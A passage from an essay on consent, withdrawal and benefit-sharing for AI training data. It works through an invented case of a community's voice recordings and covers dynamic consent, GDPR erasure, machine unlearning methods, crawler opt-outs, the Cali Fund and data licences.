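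Bruns and Winkler accept that dynamic platforms can be useful but reject requiring consent for each study. They argue that if donors need more information, a biobank can tell them about every study and let them withdraw, without asking them to agree each time. Compulsory requests would also override the wishes of people who prefer broad consent, as most participants did in a survey of German cancer patients that Bruns and Winkler cite.

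Bruns and Winkler also doubt that more choices give donors more autonomy. In their example, Melvin lets study A use his genetic data but refuses study B. He may have decided on a whim, pressed the wrong button or unconsciously preferred the study led by a man. They see no duty to honour such a refusal merely because Melvin made it.

The argument is a fair warning against treating every click as a considered decision, but it also applies to choices that Bruns and Winkler would respect. Melvin could refuse to join the biobank, or withdraw from it completely, for equally bad reasons, and they would let him. They need to explain why his whim counts when he rejects the whole biobank but not when he rejects one study. The cost of handling thousands of separate choices might justify the difference, but that justification isn't based on autonomy.

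Their point about information is stronger, at least for biobanks, where a donor who learns of a study in time can withdraw before it begins. But the point depends on withdrawal being effective. People who learn of a training run after it has finished can no longer prevent the model from learning from their data, so the developer has to contact them before the run.

### When most people do not reply

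An invented example shows how much depends on the meaning of silence. Suppose 10,000 people have each contributed voice recordings, and a developer sends them five requests over several years. Each time, 60% answer, and everyone who answers says yes. If the answers are independent and silence means no, the share who have agreed to all five is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078

or about 8%, which is 778 people. Each request on its own still has about 6,000 supporters, so five unrelated studies could manage well enough. The loss becomes serious when one product needs all five permissions, for example to keep the recordings, train on them, fine-tune, sell a voice service and release the weights.

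Real answers would not be independent, because some people answer every request and others answer none. If the same 6,000 people answered every time, 60% would remain. Response rates could also be higher than 60%. Two smaller studies within CHRIS had participation rates of 77% and 86%, which would leave 27% and 47% of participants after five independent requests.

If silence counted as consent and 5% of people refused each request, about 77% would remain after five requests. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* (2023) suggests this approach for people who have already given broad consent. They would receive an email about each use, with a link to opt out. This would preserve far more data than requiring people to reply yes each time, but many people who counted as agreeing might never have opened the email.

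In the Australian trial, staff invited 226 people to join CTRL when they entered the study. Of these, 37 registered, 66 declined and most of the rest did nothing. If silence had counted as agreement, about 70% would have joined instead of 16%. Silence is a weak basis for consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be unambiguous, and an Indigenous people that has not replied has not given free, prior and informed consent.

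A community board can avoid much of this problem by answering once for everyone. Teare and colleagues note that researchers have explored dynamic consent for group decisions, including decisions by Indigenous communities about genetic samples. A small board could still become overworked if ten developers each sent it several requests a year, so the developers should pay for its time.

### What a refusal can still change

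A new study using a biobank's samples cannot begin until the biobank hands some over, but a developer can put a trained model to a new use without getting anything more from the people whose data it learned from. If they refuse, their refusal prevents that use only if the developer chooses to honor it or a contract requires the developer to. The table shows what their answer can change at each point.

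| Request | What a refusal can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Next training run | The developer leaves the recordings out | Models it has already trained |
| Fine-tuning on the recordings | The developer does not build the specialised tool | The general model |
| New product from an existing model | The developer drops the product or blocks a feature | What the model has learned |
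| Release of weights | The developer keeps control of the model | Any copies it has already released |

A refusal is most effective before training. The developer can check people's current choices on a fixed date, remove the recordings of anyone who has refused, and then begin training. Choices changed during a training run would apply to the next run. The airline comparison fits this arrangement well, because passengers can reasonably lose the right to get off once the plane is moving, provided they knew the departure time.

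Even then, the community's stories could still reach the new model if it is distilled from the old one, so an agreement should require permission for distillation as well as for direct training.

Once a model exists, a refusal works best against features that the developer can switch off separately. For example, a storyteller could refuse an advertising service that uses her voice without affecting anyone else's use of the model. But the developer could not switch off her influence on the model's grammar in the same way, unless it had built the model from removable parts.

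Recent writing on health data has begun to consider AI training. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* (2026) finds dynamic consent and meta-consent attractive for new collections that may contribute to AI development, but warns that they depend on digital access and continued communication. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* (2026), which covers mental-health data that phones and wearable sensors collect automatically, notes that a person's data may be difficult to remove from a trained model after that person withdraws. It proposes combining parts of dynamic consent with broad consent, partly because asking about every study could tire participants and slow large projects.

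A hybrid of this kind would suit the community's recordings better than either form alone. The community's board could approve transcription and language teaching once, receive regular reports on them, and require a new request for anything else. Hutiri and colleagues propose checking permission again when a user requests an output, which would add a control after training. Software could do this automatically for a recognisable voice, but it would be much harder to identify which answers drew on a particular story.

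### What should trigger a new request

A developer cannot ask about every update, so the parties need to agree in advance which changes require a new decision. Biobanks have not fully solved this problem. *The research relationship* (2025) observes that it can remain unclear when researchers need additional consent. Sheehan and colleagues would reserve renewed consent for special circumstances, such as changes in policy or in who can access the data. They also list developments that biobanks did not anticipate, including whole-genome sequencing, partnerships with drug companies and much wider data sharing. These correspond quite closely to a model gaining a new capability, a new market and new users.

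New capabilities are the hardest of these to define, because models improve gradually and developers update them often. The community and the developer would argue over what counts as "a significant improvement in speech", so they could agree on a test. For example, the developer might have to ask again if a model could imitate a storyteller from ten seconds of audio well enough to fool half of her relatives. The developer would need to run the test before each release and give the board the results. The agreement should also cover unexpected abilities that affect the community, whether the developer, a user or a storyteller discovers them.

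A change of user is easier to recognise. The developer knows when it sells the model to another company, gives a government agency access or starts sharing the weights with partners. It should also have to ask the community again if someone buys the developer itself, since the community agreed to deal with the previous owners. The existing permission could cover ordinary new customers as long as they accepted the same limits.

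A change of sector matters because the same ability can serve very different purposes. A synthetic voice that reads stories to schoolchildren may also be able to sell insurance without any technical changes. The permission should therefore name the sectors it covers, and the developer should have to ask again before entering another.

Only major changes need a full vote. The developer could report routine updates twice a year, give the board a month to object to moderate changes, and wait for its explicit approval before cloning a voice, entering a new market or releasing the weights. The existing service could continue while the board considered a major request, but the new use could not start. Otherwise, the developer could launch before asking, and the board would have to decide whether to shut down a product that already had customers.

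The developer has an interest in deciding that nothing important has changed, so the board, or an auditor it trusts, should be able to declare that a trigger has occurred. To do so, they would need access to test results and customer categories. This could work for a model the developer runs on its own machines, but once the developer releases the weights, nobody would be in a position to send the board a request.

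## Withdrawing data from a dataset and from a trained model

A right to withdraw could help the community with the 500 hours of recordings. If it could take the recordings back, it would need to know less about a model's later uses before consenting, just as a customer who is unsure of their size can sensibly buy shoes if the shop accepts returns. But deleting the recordings is not enough if the developer goes on selling a model trained on them, because it keeps most of what it wanted the recordings for.

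### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. If a storyteller withdraws in May, the training the developer completed in March remains lawful. Her rights over the model depend on what it has retained. According to the CNIL, people must be able to exercise their rights over a trained model as well as its dataset, unless the model is anonymous. If the weights have memorised her stories or personal details, running the model may count as continuing to use her data. If they hold only patterns of grammar and pronunciation learned from her speech, the GDPR probably gives her no rights over them.

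A person can have an organisation delete data only on one of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board lists in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Withdrawn consent is a ground only if the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. A developer might claim a legitimate interest in keeping the recordings, though this would be hard to defend for stories that reveal religious beliefs. The right to erasure also has five exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair. A university could use that exception more easily than a company selling synthetic voices.

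Organisations find even ordinary deletion difficult. In 2025, 32 data-protection authorities questioned 764 organisations about erasure and rated their overall compliance as "average". Some organisations had anonymised data badly instead of deleting them, and others struggled to remove data from back-ups. Both problems would affect the recordings, because removing a storyteller's name does not disguise her voice, and restoring an old back-up after a computer failure could put her stories back into the training set.

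Regulators have stronger powers over a developer that trained a model unlawfully. Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, explains that they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, also lists an order to retrain the model. These powers would help people whose recordings a developer took without a legal basis, but not a storyteller who validly consented and later changed her mind.

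Because the GDPR protects only living individuals, the community would need a contract to withdraw as a group or on behalf of an elder who has died.

### Grades of withdrawal

Biobanks have long had to decide what withdrawal means. Budimir, Polašek and colleagues (2011), in *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, reviewed 154 publications and found that most authors supported a right to withdraw. Writers who accepted broad consent made that right one of its conditions, but they disagreed about what a donor could withdraw and when in a study.

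A biobank can offer several levels of withdrawal. It can stop contacting the donor but keep using the samples, stop giving the samples to new studies, or destroy the samples and delete the data. None of these reverses a finished study. The most limited level would be a poor fit for a storyteller whose voice is in a dataset, because the developer would keep using her voice but stop telling her about new uses. A developer that offers a "withdraw" button should therefore state which level it selects.

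With a model, the request also has to say how far it extends.

| What the request covers | What the developer can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Future collection | Stop recording and stop downloading | Collection by other companies |
| Stored dataset | Delete the recordings, transcripts and back-ups | Copies that it gave to others |
| Next model | Leave the recordings out | Traces passed on by distillation |
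| Current weights | Retrain, or try to reduce the recordings' influence | Traces that an approximate method misses |
| Downloaded copies | Publish a new version and ask users to switch | Every copy whose holder does not switch |
| Outputs already made | Delete those it stores | Audio and text that users have saved or published |

The developer can do nearly everything in the first three rows if it has kept good records, but changing the current weights is much harder.

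### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning covers methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave a strict definition of success. Training involves chance, since the developer starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of ending up with each possible model:

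P(model, after training with the data and unlearning them) = P(model, after training without the data)

Unlearning is exact if the two sides are equal for every possible model.

The simplest way to remove the influence of withdrawn data from a trained model is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Pistilli and Trevelin suspect that even retraining may leave residual effects. This can happen if the dataset still contains copies of the withdrawn data or text that the old model generated. Otherwise, a model retrained from new random weights will not be influenced by the withdrawn data.

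Even exact unlearning of a story does not remove what the model learned from published retellings of it. The storyteller also cannot confirm the removal by inspecting the weights, because different weights do not prove that the developer used different data. She needs evidence of how the developer trained the new model.

### Retraining in pieces

Retraining a general-purpose model takes weeks or months, so few developers would do it to remove one storyteller's recordings. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster way to remove data, called SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each recording is in only one shard, so it influences only one model.

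The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds the slices to training one at a time, saving the weights before each addition. When someone withdraws, the developer goes back to the weights it saved before adding that person's slice and resumes training from there without their data.

Suppose a developer uses 20 shards of equal size. If one person withdraws, it retrains one model, on about 5% of the data. If 20 people withdraw together and each is equally likely to be in any shard, some will share a shard. The chance that a particular shard contains none of them is (19/20)^20, or about 36%, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

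20 × (1 − (19/20)^20) ≈ 12.8

or about 13, with 64% of the data. With 60 withdrawals, the developer would expect to retrain 19 of the 20 shards. In their experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that SISA stopped saving time at about three requests per shard.

SISA worked well on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 withdrawals from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 withdrawals. The share of photographs for which the model's five best guesses included the right category fell by more than 19 percentage points.

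The loss was much smaller when the researchers started every shard's model from a base model they had already trained on public data. But withdrawing someone's data from the base model would require retraining that model too.

A large language model would probably lose even more from this division, because each of the 20 models would learn from a twentieth of the text. The developer would also have to run all 20 for every answer. Researchers are still developing SISA for smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers.

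A community's members might all withdraw at once, so a developer could put their recordings in a single shard and retrain only the model trained on that shard. But the other 19 models would not have learned the community's language, and in a majority vote they would overrule the one that had. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly warn that grouping the people most likely to withdraw saves time but may make the model's predictions less fair to them.

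### Adjusting the weights

Most unlearning methods for large language models are approximate. The developer keeps the existing weights and trains them a little more, using some examples of what to remove and some of what to keep. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise

a × F + b × K

where F measures how well the model still reproduces the withdrawn material, K measures its errors on everything else, and a and b set the balance between them. If a is too large, the model's general abilities suffer. If b is too large, much of the withdrawn material survives.

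In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe two widely used unlearning methods. NPO pushes the model away from each withdrawn answer, but less strongly as the answer becomes unlikely. RMU disrupts the model's internal signals for the withdrawn material while keeping its signals for other material close to what they were.

Researchers mostly evaluate these methods on a few standard tests. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. Xu and colleagues report an experiment in which a method named ReGLU reduced a model's average score on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, where guessing would score about 25%. The model kept at least 95% of its performance on a general knowledge test.

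The best unlearning method depends on what the evaluators measure. OpenUnlearning, a comparison on TOFU, found that GradDiff suppressed the invented facts strongly but scored badly on privacy, because the resulting model behaved too differently from one that had never learned them. If a model does unusually badly on one storyteller's words, people may be able to infer that she withdrew. When the evaluators left privacy out of the score, GradDiff overtook methods that had ranked above it.

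People can often recover knowledge that a developer thought it had removed from a model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls current solutions immature. A low score right after unlearning therefore does not show that the knowledge is gone. The developer may only have taught the model not to produce it, which Xu and colleagues classify as suppression.

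Tests on real models also lack a proper comparison. *FIT to Forget* (2026) tested repeated removal requests on five open-weight models with 6 to 14 billion weights. The original pre-training data were unavailable, so the researchers could not train comparison models that had never learned the withdrawn material. Instead, they fine-tuned the models on synthetic data and then removed part of that data.

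This limits what the community could learn from such tests, because removing a few recently added facts is different from removing 500 hours of speech that contributed to all of the model's ability in a language. A developer could honestly report the test results, but it could not honestly promise that the model was the same as one never trained on the stories.

### Models with removable parts

A developer can prepare for withdrawal by keeping each contributor's influence in a separate part of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a text model this way in *FlexOlmo*. They began with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner would copy part of it, train the copy on its own data and send back only the resulting module. The public model stays fixed during this training, so the module learns to work with it and therefore with other owners' modules. A component called a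 router chooses which modules process each piece of text. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer removes that owner's module and its entry in the router, without retraining anything.

The researchers tested the design by dividing existing datasets among imaginary owners. With four modules, including the public one, the model averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation. With twice as much, enough to use all the data, it scored 51.5. In this test, separability lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best conventional model.

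A version of the model with three modules needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model based on the same 7-billion-weight design. Removing a module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks.

While a module is in place, it can still leak its data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, and it could reproduce a long passage almost exactly in 0.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the documents. They recommend additional privacy protection during training for owners with sensitive data.

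The community would like several features of this design. The recordings would never leave the community's computers, and a withdrawal would be complete as long as the stories were only in the community's own module. To confirm that they were, the developer would have to check that the public model had not already learned from a scraped copy of them.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Each owner's module was trained on 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 150 words a minute, 500 hours of speech contain about 4.5 million words, thousands of times fewer. The community would probably need a much smaller module, which might work well for transcription but would not enable the model to discuss chemistry in the language.

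*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) separates data differently, moving hazardous knowledge into removable modules so that a developer can give authorised users the full model and release a version without those modules. The two versions had almost the same general ability. After removing the modules, the researchers also applied a light round of approximate unlearning, presumably because some of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. A developer could similarly keep the community's module on its own machines and release the rest of the weights.

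Another design stores facts in a database so that an operator can delete them individually. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) checked 36,684 answers from such a model. It compared answers given when the database was complete, after a deletion, and after a deletion with the database switched off. Earlier tests used a single overall score, which could not show where an answer came from if it was still correct after a deletion. A database suits names and dates better than pronunciation, which a model has to learn in its weights.

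### Opt-outs from datasets and crawlers

The Stack, a large public collection of source code for training models, lets programmers check whether it includes their code and request its removal. The maintainers then publish a new version, and the terms of use require people who downloaded an earlier one to update. This is better than most datasets offer, but removal does not change a model already trained on the old version. Nobody asked the programmers for consent first, so they also have to discover the collection and request removal themselves. Bommasani and colleagues object that opt-outs therefore favour developers, who do not need consent for each new and unexpected use.

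Website owners can also try to keep out crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically. They usually do this with robots.txt, a small file that lists what crawlers should not take. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that the file is not legally binding, so compliance is largely voluntary. For personal data, however, the CNIL says that a developer relying on legitimate interest must not scrape a site whose owner refuses scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

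Even when a crawler obeys the file, the file does not protect everyone whose data are on the site. Only the site's owner can write it, so a storyteller whose voice is in a university's online archive has to persuade the university to block crawlers. The file also does not apply to copies on other sites or to pages a crawler has already collected.

Developers can keep using those older copies after a site shuts out new crawlers. The training data in *FlexOlmo*, for example, included Reddit posts collected before Reddit restricted access in 2023, and articles from news sites, many of which have since closed access. The researchers chose these sources to imitate data that owners might withhold.

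Taking down a whole dataset has the same limitation. Longpre and colleagues describe how LAION-5B, an image dataset, was taken offline only after people reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. By then many developers had used it, and taking it offline could not delete their copies or change their models.

### The CNIL's advice on retraining

The CNIL recommends that developers leave a reasonable time between informing people and training the model, and suggests letting people object during that time without giving a reason.

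If someone exercises their rights after training and the model contains personal data, a developer that still holds the training data should retrain the model by default. It can group requests and take up to three months. It should then give users the new version and require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions. If the developer can show that retraining would be disproportionate, it may filter the model's outputs instead, provided the filters are effective. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data to a blacklist of names, which would itself keep a record of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

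This advice could work well for a transcription tool that the developer can fine-tune again in a few days, but it is much less realistic for a large general-purpose model. Pistilli and Trevelin object that such frequent retraining would use a lot of money and energy, and doubt that it is proportionate for open-source models without commercial backing. In 2025 the CNIL itself accepted that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request. The developers of the largest models, who hold data on the most people, will therefore often have the strongest justification for using filters instead of retraining.

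A filter can still stop a hosted model from reciting a storyteller's family history or answering in her voice, which may be all she wants. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so the protection lasts only while the developer maintains the filter and keeps others from running the model without it.

### After a release

Once a developer has released the weights, withdrawal depends on people it may not know. The CNIL recommends tracking downloads, notifying recipients and using licences that require them to respect later withdrawals. These steps are worth taking, but some recipients will ignore them. If 2,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% switch to a corrected version, 100 people still have the old one and can make more copies. The Havasupai could recover their blood because there were 151 samples in a freezer, but no one can collect every copy of a released model in that way.

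People who have built on the old weights also have a reason to keep them. A company that fine-tuned the model for a hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning and safety tests on the new version, even if it had never heard of the withdrawn recordings.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between everything a removal request covers and the part that an operator can change and inspect. If the request covers copies held by others, the operator cannot claim success by leaving those copies out. Another company's statement that it has deleted its copy does not prove that it has. A developer that has released its weights should therefore tell the storyteller which copies it has changed and which it has not, rather than that it has removed her data.

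The only dependable protection is to act before the release. The developer could first run the model on its own machines for a year, so that the community could hear what it does and withdraw while withdrawal still works. A permanent right to withdraw makes no sense for released weights trained on the recordings, and a contract that offers one is misleading.

### When a whole community withdraws

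Suppose an advertising company buys the developer and the community withdraws all 500 hours of recordings. The model also learned the language from 100 hours of broadcasts by other speakers, who have not objected. A model retrained without the recordings would lose the storytellers' versions of the stories and speak the language less well, but it would still have some ability in the language from the broadcasts. Its ability to recognise speech in other languages would hardly change.

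That seems fair in principle. The community can take back what its own recordings contributed, but it has no claim to what other people taught the model. The downriver people, for example, may want a model that understands their shared language. In practice, the two contributions are hard to separate without retraining. DUSK, one of the tests that Xu and colleagues list, uses overlapping documents to check whether a method removes what only the withdrawn documents contained and keeps what other documents also contain.

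Retraining would not satisfy a community that objects to outsiders using the language at all, because the retrained model, though weaker, could still translate private conversations. Switching off the language in the developer's service would do more to prevent this, even though the weights would not change. But other speakers would also lose the service, so the community should not be able to demand this alone. The agreement should specify whether withdrawal means removing the recordings' influence, ending a service or both.

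Withdrawal can also hurt members of the community. Deaf speakers may depend on the captions, and a school may have built lessons around the transcription tool. The community could ask for a few months' notice before the tool shuts down, or for a copy of a small transcription model to run itself. It would need the agreement of the storytellers who wanted to withdraw, since their voices would have helped train the copy.

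Considering withdrawal requests one at a time can hide how much data has been withdrawn in total. Suppose 25 storytellers each recorded 20 hours, and they withdraw one by one over five years. Each request covers only 4% of the recordings, so the developer could argue every time that retraining would be disproportionate, and the model would still be unchanged after everyone had withdrawn. The developer should therefore add each new request to those it has not yet carried out, and retrain when the total passes a limit that the community agreed to before training, such as 10% of the recordings.

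## Benefit-sharing when no single use can be traced

A developer that cannot remove a community's recordings from its model can still pay for them. Benefit-sharing means returning money, access, skills or other gains to those who supplied a resource or knowledge. It seems well suited to unforeseeable uses, since the parties can agree on a share of the income without knowing what will earn it. Governments have written the most detailed benefit-sharing rules for plants, animals and microbes, whose genes companies use in medicines, cosmetics and crops.

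### Permission and payment under the Nagoya Protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognises each country's right to control access to the genetic resources in its territory. The Nagoya Protocol, added in 2010 and in force since 2014, sets out how users should obtain these resources and share the benefits of using them. The United States has not ratified either agreement.

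Suppose a company wants to study a shrub that an Indigenous people uses against skin infections. It first applies to the country's government for prior informed consent. If national law gives the people a right over the shrub, the company also needs the people's consent or "approval and involvement". The same applies to the people's knowledge of its use. A people whose government does not recognise its rights may therefore get little from the Protocol.

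The company and the providers then negotiate a contract, which the Protocol calls "mutually agreed terms". An annex suggests benefits they might share, such as a fee for each sample, payments when a drug passes a trial, royalties, joint research and training. The government issues a permit and enters it in an international online register. Countries where companies do their research must have checkpoints, such as a patent office or a research funder, that collect information on where users got their material.

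The Protocol's list of possible contract terms covers changes in use, including later use by third parties and "changes of intent". A university might get quick permission to study the shrub's biology and then discover that one of its compounds would make a good sweetener. If the contract has a change-of-intent clause, the university has to negotiate again before it sells anything. The clause is practical because the shrub stays identifiable, and each laboratory that receives a sample can also receive the permit.

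People who accept a share of future income also accept the risk that there will be little to share. In the 1990s South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a plant that the San had long chewed on hunting trips. The council had not consulted the San, but in 2003 it agreed to give them 8% of its milestone payments and 6% of its royalties. No successful drug followed, so the San received little. A fixed fee at the start would have protected them better.

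Patent law offers some help with tracing. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples welcomes a treaty that the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted in May 2024. Under this treaty, states must require patent applicants to disclose the country of origin of any genetic resources their invention is based on. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about such resources, applicants must name the people or community who provided that knowledge. The treaty has no provision on sharing benefits, though a later review could revisit this.

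Most of the community's 500 hours of stories would fall outside the WIPO treaty because they are not about genetic resources. But one story might mention which shrub heals a skin infection. If a chemist later asks a general-purpose model for promising antifungal plants and it suggests the shrub because of that story, the chemist will not know whom to name in a patent application. The treaty allows applicants who do not know the source to say so.

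### Gene sequences in a common pool

The Nagoya system depends on someone handing over a physical sample. Scientists can also read an organism's genetic code and store it digitally (John and Chandrashekar, *CBD COP17*, 2026). Negotiators call the result digital sequence information. Anyone can download these sequences from public databases, so a company on another continent can work on the organism's genes without a physical sample.

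A researcher might compare 10,000 genetic sequences from 80 countries, notice a pattern and design an enzyme that matches none of them. Separate contracts with every provider would cost more than most enzymes bring in, and nobody could say what share each provider deserved. A country that restricted access to its own sequences would gain little if a related species grew across the border. Governments also disagreed about whether the Nagoya Protocol, which they had written for physical material, covered sequences.

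The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity chose a common fund for sharing benefits from genetic sequence data at their sixteenth conference (COP16) in Cali, Colombia. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), provides the basis for the Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025. A company that uses sequences pays according to its size and earnings, and does not have to identify which sequences it used.

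### Who pays the Cali Fund

The Cali Fund's *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026) describes the fund as the first of its kind to be funded mainly by private companies. The fund expects payments from users in sectors that benefit from sequence data "directly or indirectly". These users include drug, cosmetics and biotechnology companies, and plant and animal breeders. The suggested rate is 1% of annual profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company with a 10% profit margin would pay the same either way, but a company making a loss would owe nothing under the profit option.

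Small firms are exempt. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* explains that a company should contribute if it meets two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover, and $5 million in average profit over the previous three years.

The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two British firms, Prozomix and TierraViva AI, had paid $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. Two others had pledged another $3,571.

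The main reason is that nobody has to pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had passed, or was considering, a law to encourage payments. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money and assurance that national governments will not charge them twice. The drug industry's international federation says the mechanism overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how its members use sequence data. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, which is fair, but its first 20 months are strong evidence against relying on voluntary payments.

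### What the 2026 conference changed

The fund's rules came up again at the next conference, COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*, a letter inviting ministers to talks, set out the remaining disputes. One was whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use sequence data. A company with $10 billion in revenue, of which $200 million came from such products, would pay $10 million under the first rule and $200,000 under the second. The second rule would also bring back the problem the fund was meant to avoid, because someone would have to decide which products use sequence data.

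The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision submitted by the conference's president, would keep the suggested rates for now, invite views on a products-based option, and create a working group, if funding is available, to report to COP18 in 2028. It also asks for views on what "direct and indirect use" means. The answer could matter to AI developers, because a company that trains a model on public sequences and sells access to drug firms might count as a direct user, an indirect user, or neither.

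Under the draft, half of any early payments would go to needs that Indigenous Peoples and local communities identify. Of this half, 90% would go to those in developing countries and countries in economic transition, and 10% to those in developed ones. The money could reach them through governments or through institutions they choose, subject to national law. But the fund's steering committee could pay out before COP18 only if the fund reached $150 million, and by October it had received about $7,000.

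If the fund did reach that sum, the Sámi, the Māori and every other eligible community in developed countries would share $7.5 million.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts, so the final decision probably resembles the draft, though delegates may have changed details in the closing session. Delegates did not solve the shortage of money. The Convention's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources but leaves out the Cali Fund.

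### How far training data resemble gene sequences

Training data pose the same difficulties. Developers pool them, copy them freely and make products that they cannot trace to any one contributor. The pooled data are very valuable even though each contribution is worth almost nothing alone. A fund that charged AI companies a share of their revenue would avoid the tracing problem, as the Cali Fund does, and could collect most of its money from a few dozen large developers.

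The Cali Fund is only a partial model for sharing the benefits of AI training data. Governments had already agreed in 1992 that countries have rights over genetic resources, but they have no such agreement about stories or photographs. The fund's money also has an obvious purpose, since nearly everyone at a biodiversity conference wants to protect nature. People whose data trained a language model have no common cause of that kind.

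People may object strongly to the commercial use of a plant, especially a sacred one, but the most important difference is that a voice or a family history exposes particular people in a way that most plant sequences do not. A recording of someone's voice can be used to imitate them, for example. The Convention excludes human genetic resources, so it would not have covered the Havasupai blood samples. The Cali Fund therefore addresses the financial part of the problem, but the stories raise other problems too.

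### Different terms for different users

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which legal scholars at the University of Pretoria developed with partners, builds benefit-sharing into a dataset's licence. Users in developing countries can use the dataset much as they would under an ordinary open licence, while those in wealthier countries have to give something back to the community, in money or in kind.

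The Esethu framework, which a group of African language researchers published in 2025, works on a similar principle. It aims to use income from commercial licences to pay for collecting more data. Its first dataset contains recordings of native speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language, reading aloud.

Licences like these correct an unfairness in ordinary open licensing, which gives a start-up in Nairobi and one of the world's largest companies the same free access even though the large company can profit far more. The money also goes to a known community instead of a general fund. A developer that wanted the 500 hours of recordings could accept terms such as no fee for a local school, a fixed fee for research, and a share of revenue for a commercial transcription service.

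A revenue share is easy to calculate for a service that depends on the recordings, but much harder for a general-purpose model that uses them a little in everything it does. Terms based on a company's location can also fail. A local start-up could train a model under the generous local terms and release the weights for a foreign company to download. Unless the licence also covers models and someone can enforce it, the foreign company can avoid paying. Te Hiku Media's licence covers models, but Te Hiku relies mainly on keeping its models on its own machines.

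### Collecting societies and levies

Musicians have long faced a smaller version of this problem, because no songwriter can negotiate with every radio station. They join collecting societies, which license all their members' songs together and divide the income. In 2024 GEMA, the German society, proposed a licence that would charge AI music services 30% of their net income. That is 300 times the Cali Fund's revenue rate. A higher rate is understandable because a music generator depends almost entirely on music and may compete with the musicians, while a drug company has many other costs and inputs.

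Collecting societies suit people who own copyright and have registered their works. A traditional song with no known author may earn its community nothing, while an outsider who recorded an arrangement of it collects a royalty.

A levy can be collected before anyone registers a work. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s, because nobody could monitor what people taped at home. In 2023 the legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on the output of generative AI systems, to be spent through collecting societies' social and cultural funds. A committee of India's industry department went further in December 2025, proposing that developers be allowed to train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, provided they paid a share of their revenue. Copyright owners would have a right to payment but could not refuse to let their work be used for training.

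### Paying by contribution

Paying people according to what their data added seems fairer, but the simplest way to measure this fails when contributors have similar data. That method trains the model with and without someone's data and compares the results. Suppose two archives hold similar recordings, and a transcription tool would be worth $90,000 if trained on either archive alone and $100,000 if trained on both. Removing either archive lowers the value by only $10,000, so the method pays each archive $10,000 and credits the remaining $80,000 to no one.

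The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that Ghorbani and Zou applied to training data in 2019, corrects this. It imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order, records how much each one adds on arrival, and takes the average. An archive that arrives first adds $90,000, and one that arrives second adds $10,000, so each receives

(90,000 + 10,000) / 2 = $50,000

and the payments add up to the full value. The method is expensive, however. An exact calculation needs the value of a model trained on every possible combination of contributors. For 25 storytellers there are 2^25 combinations, or more than 33 million. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations or from much smaller models.

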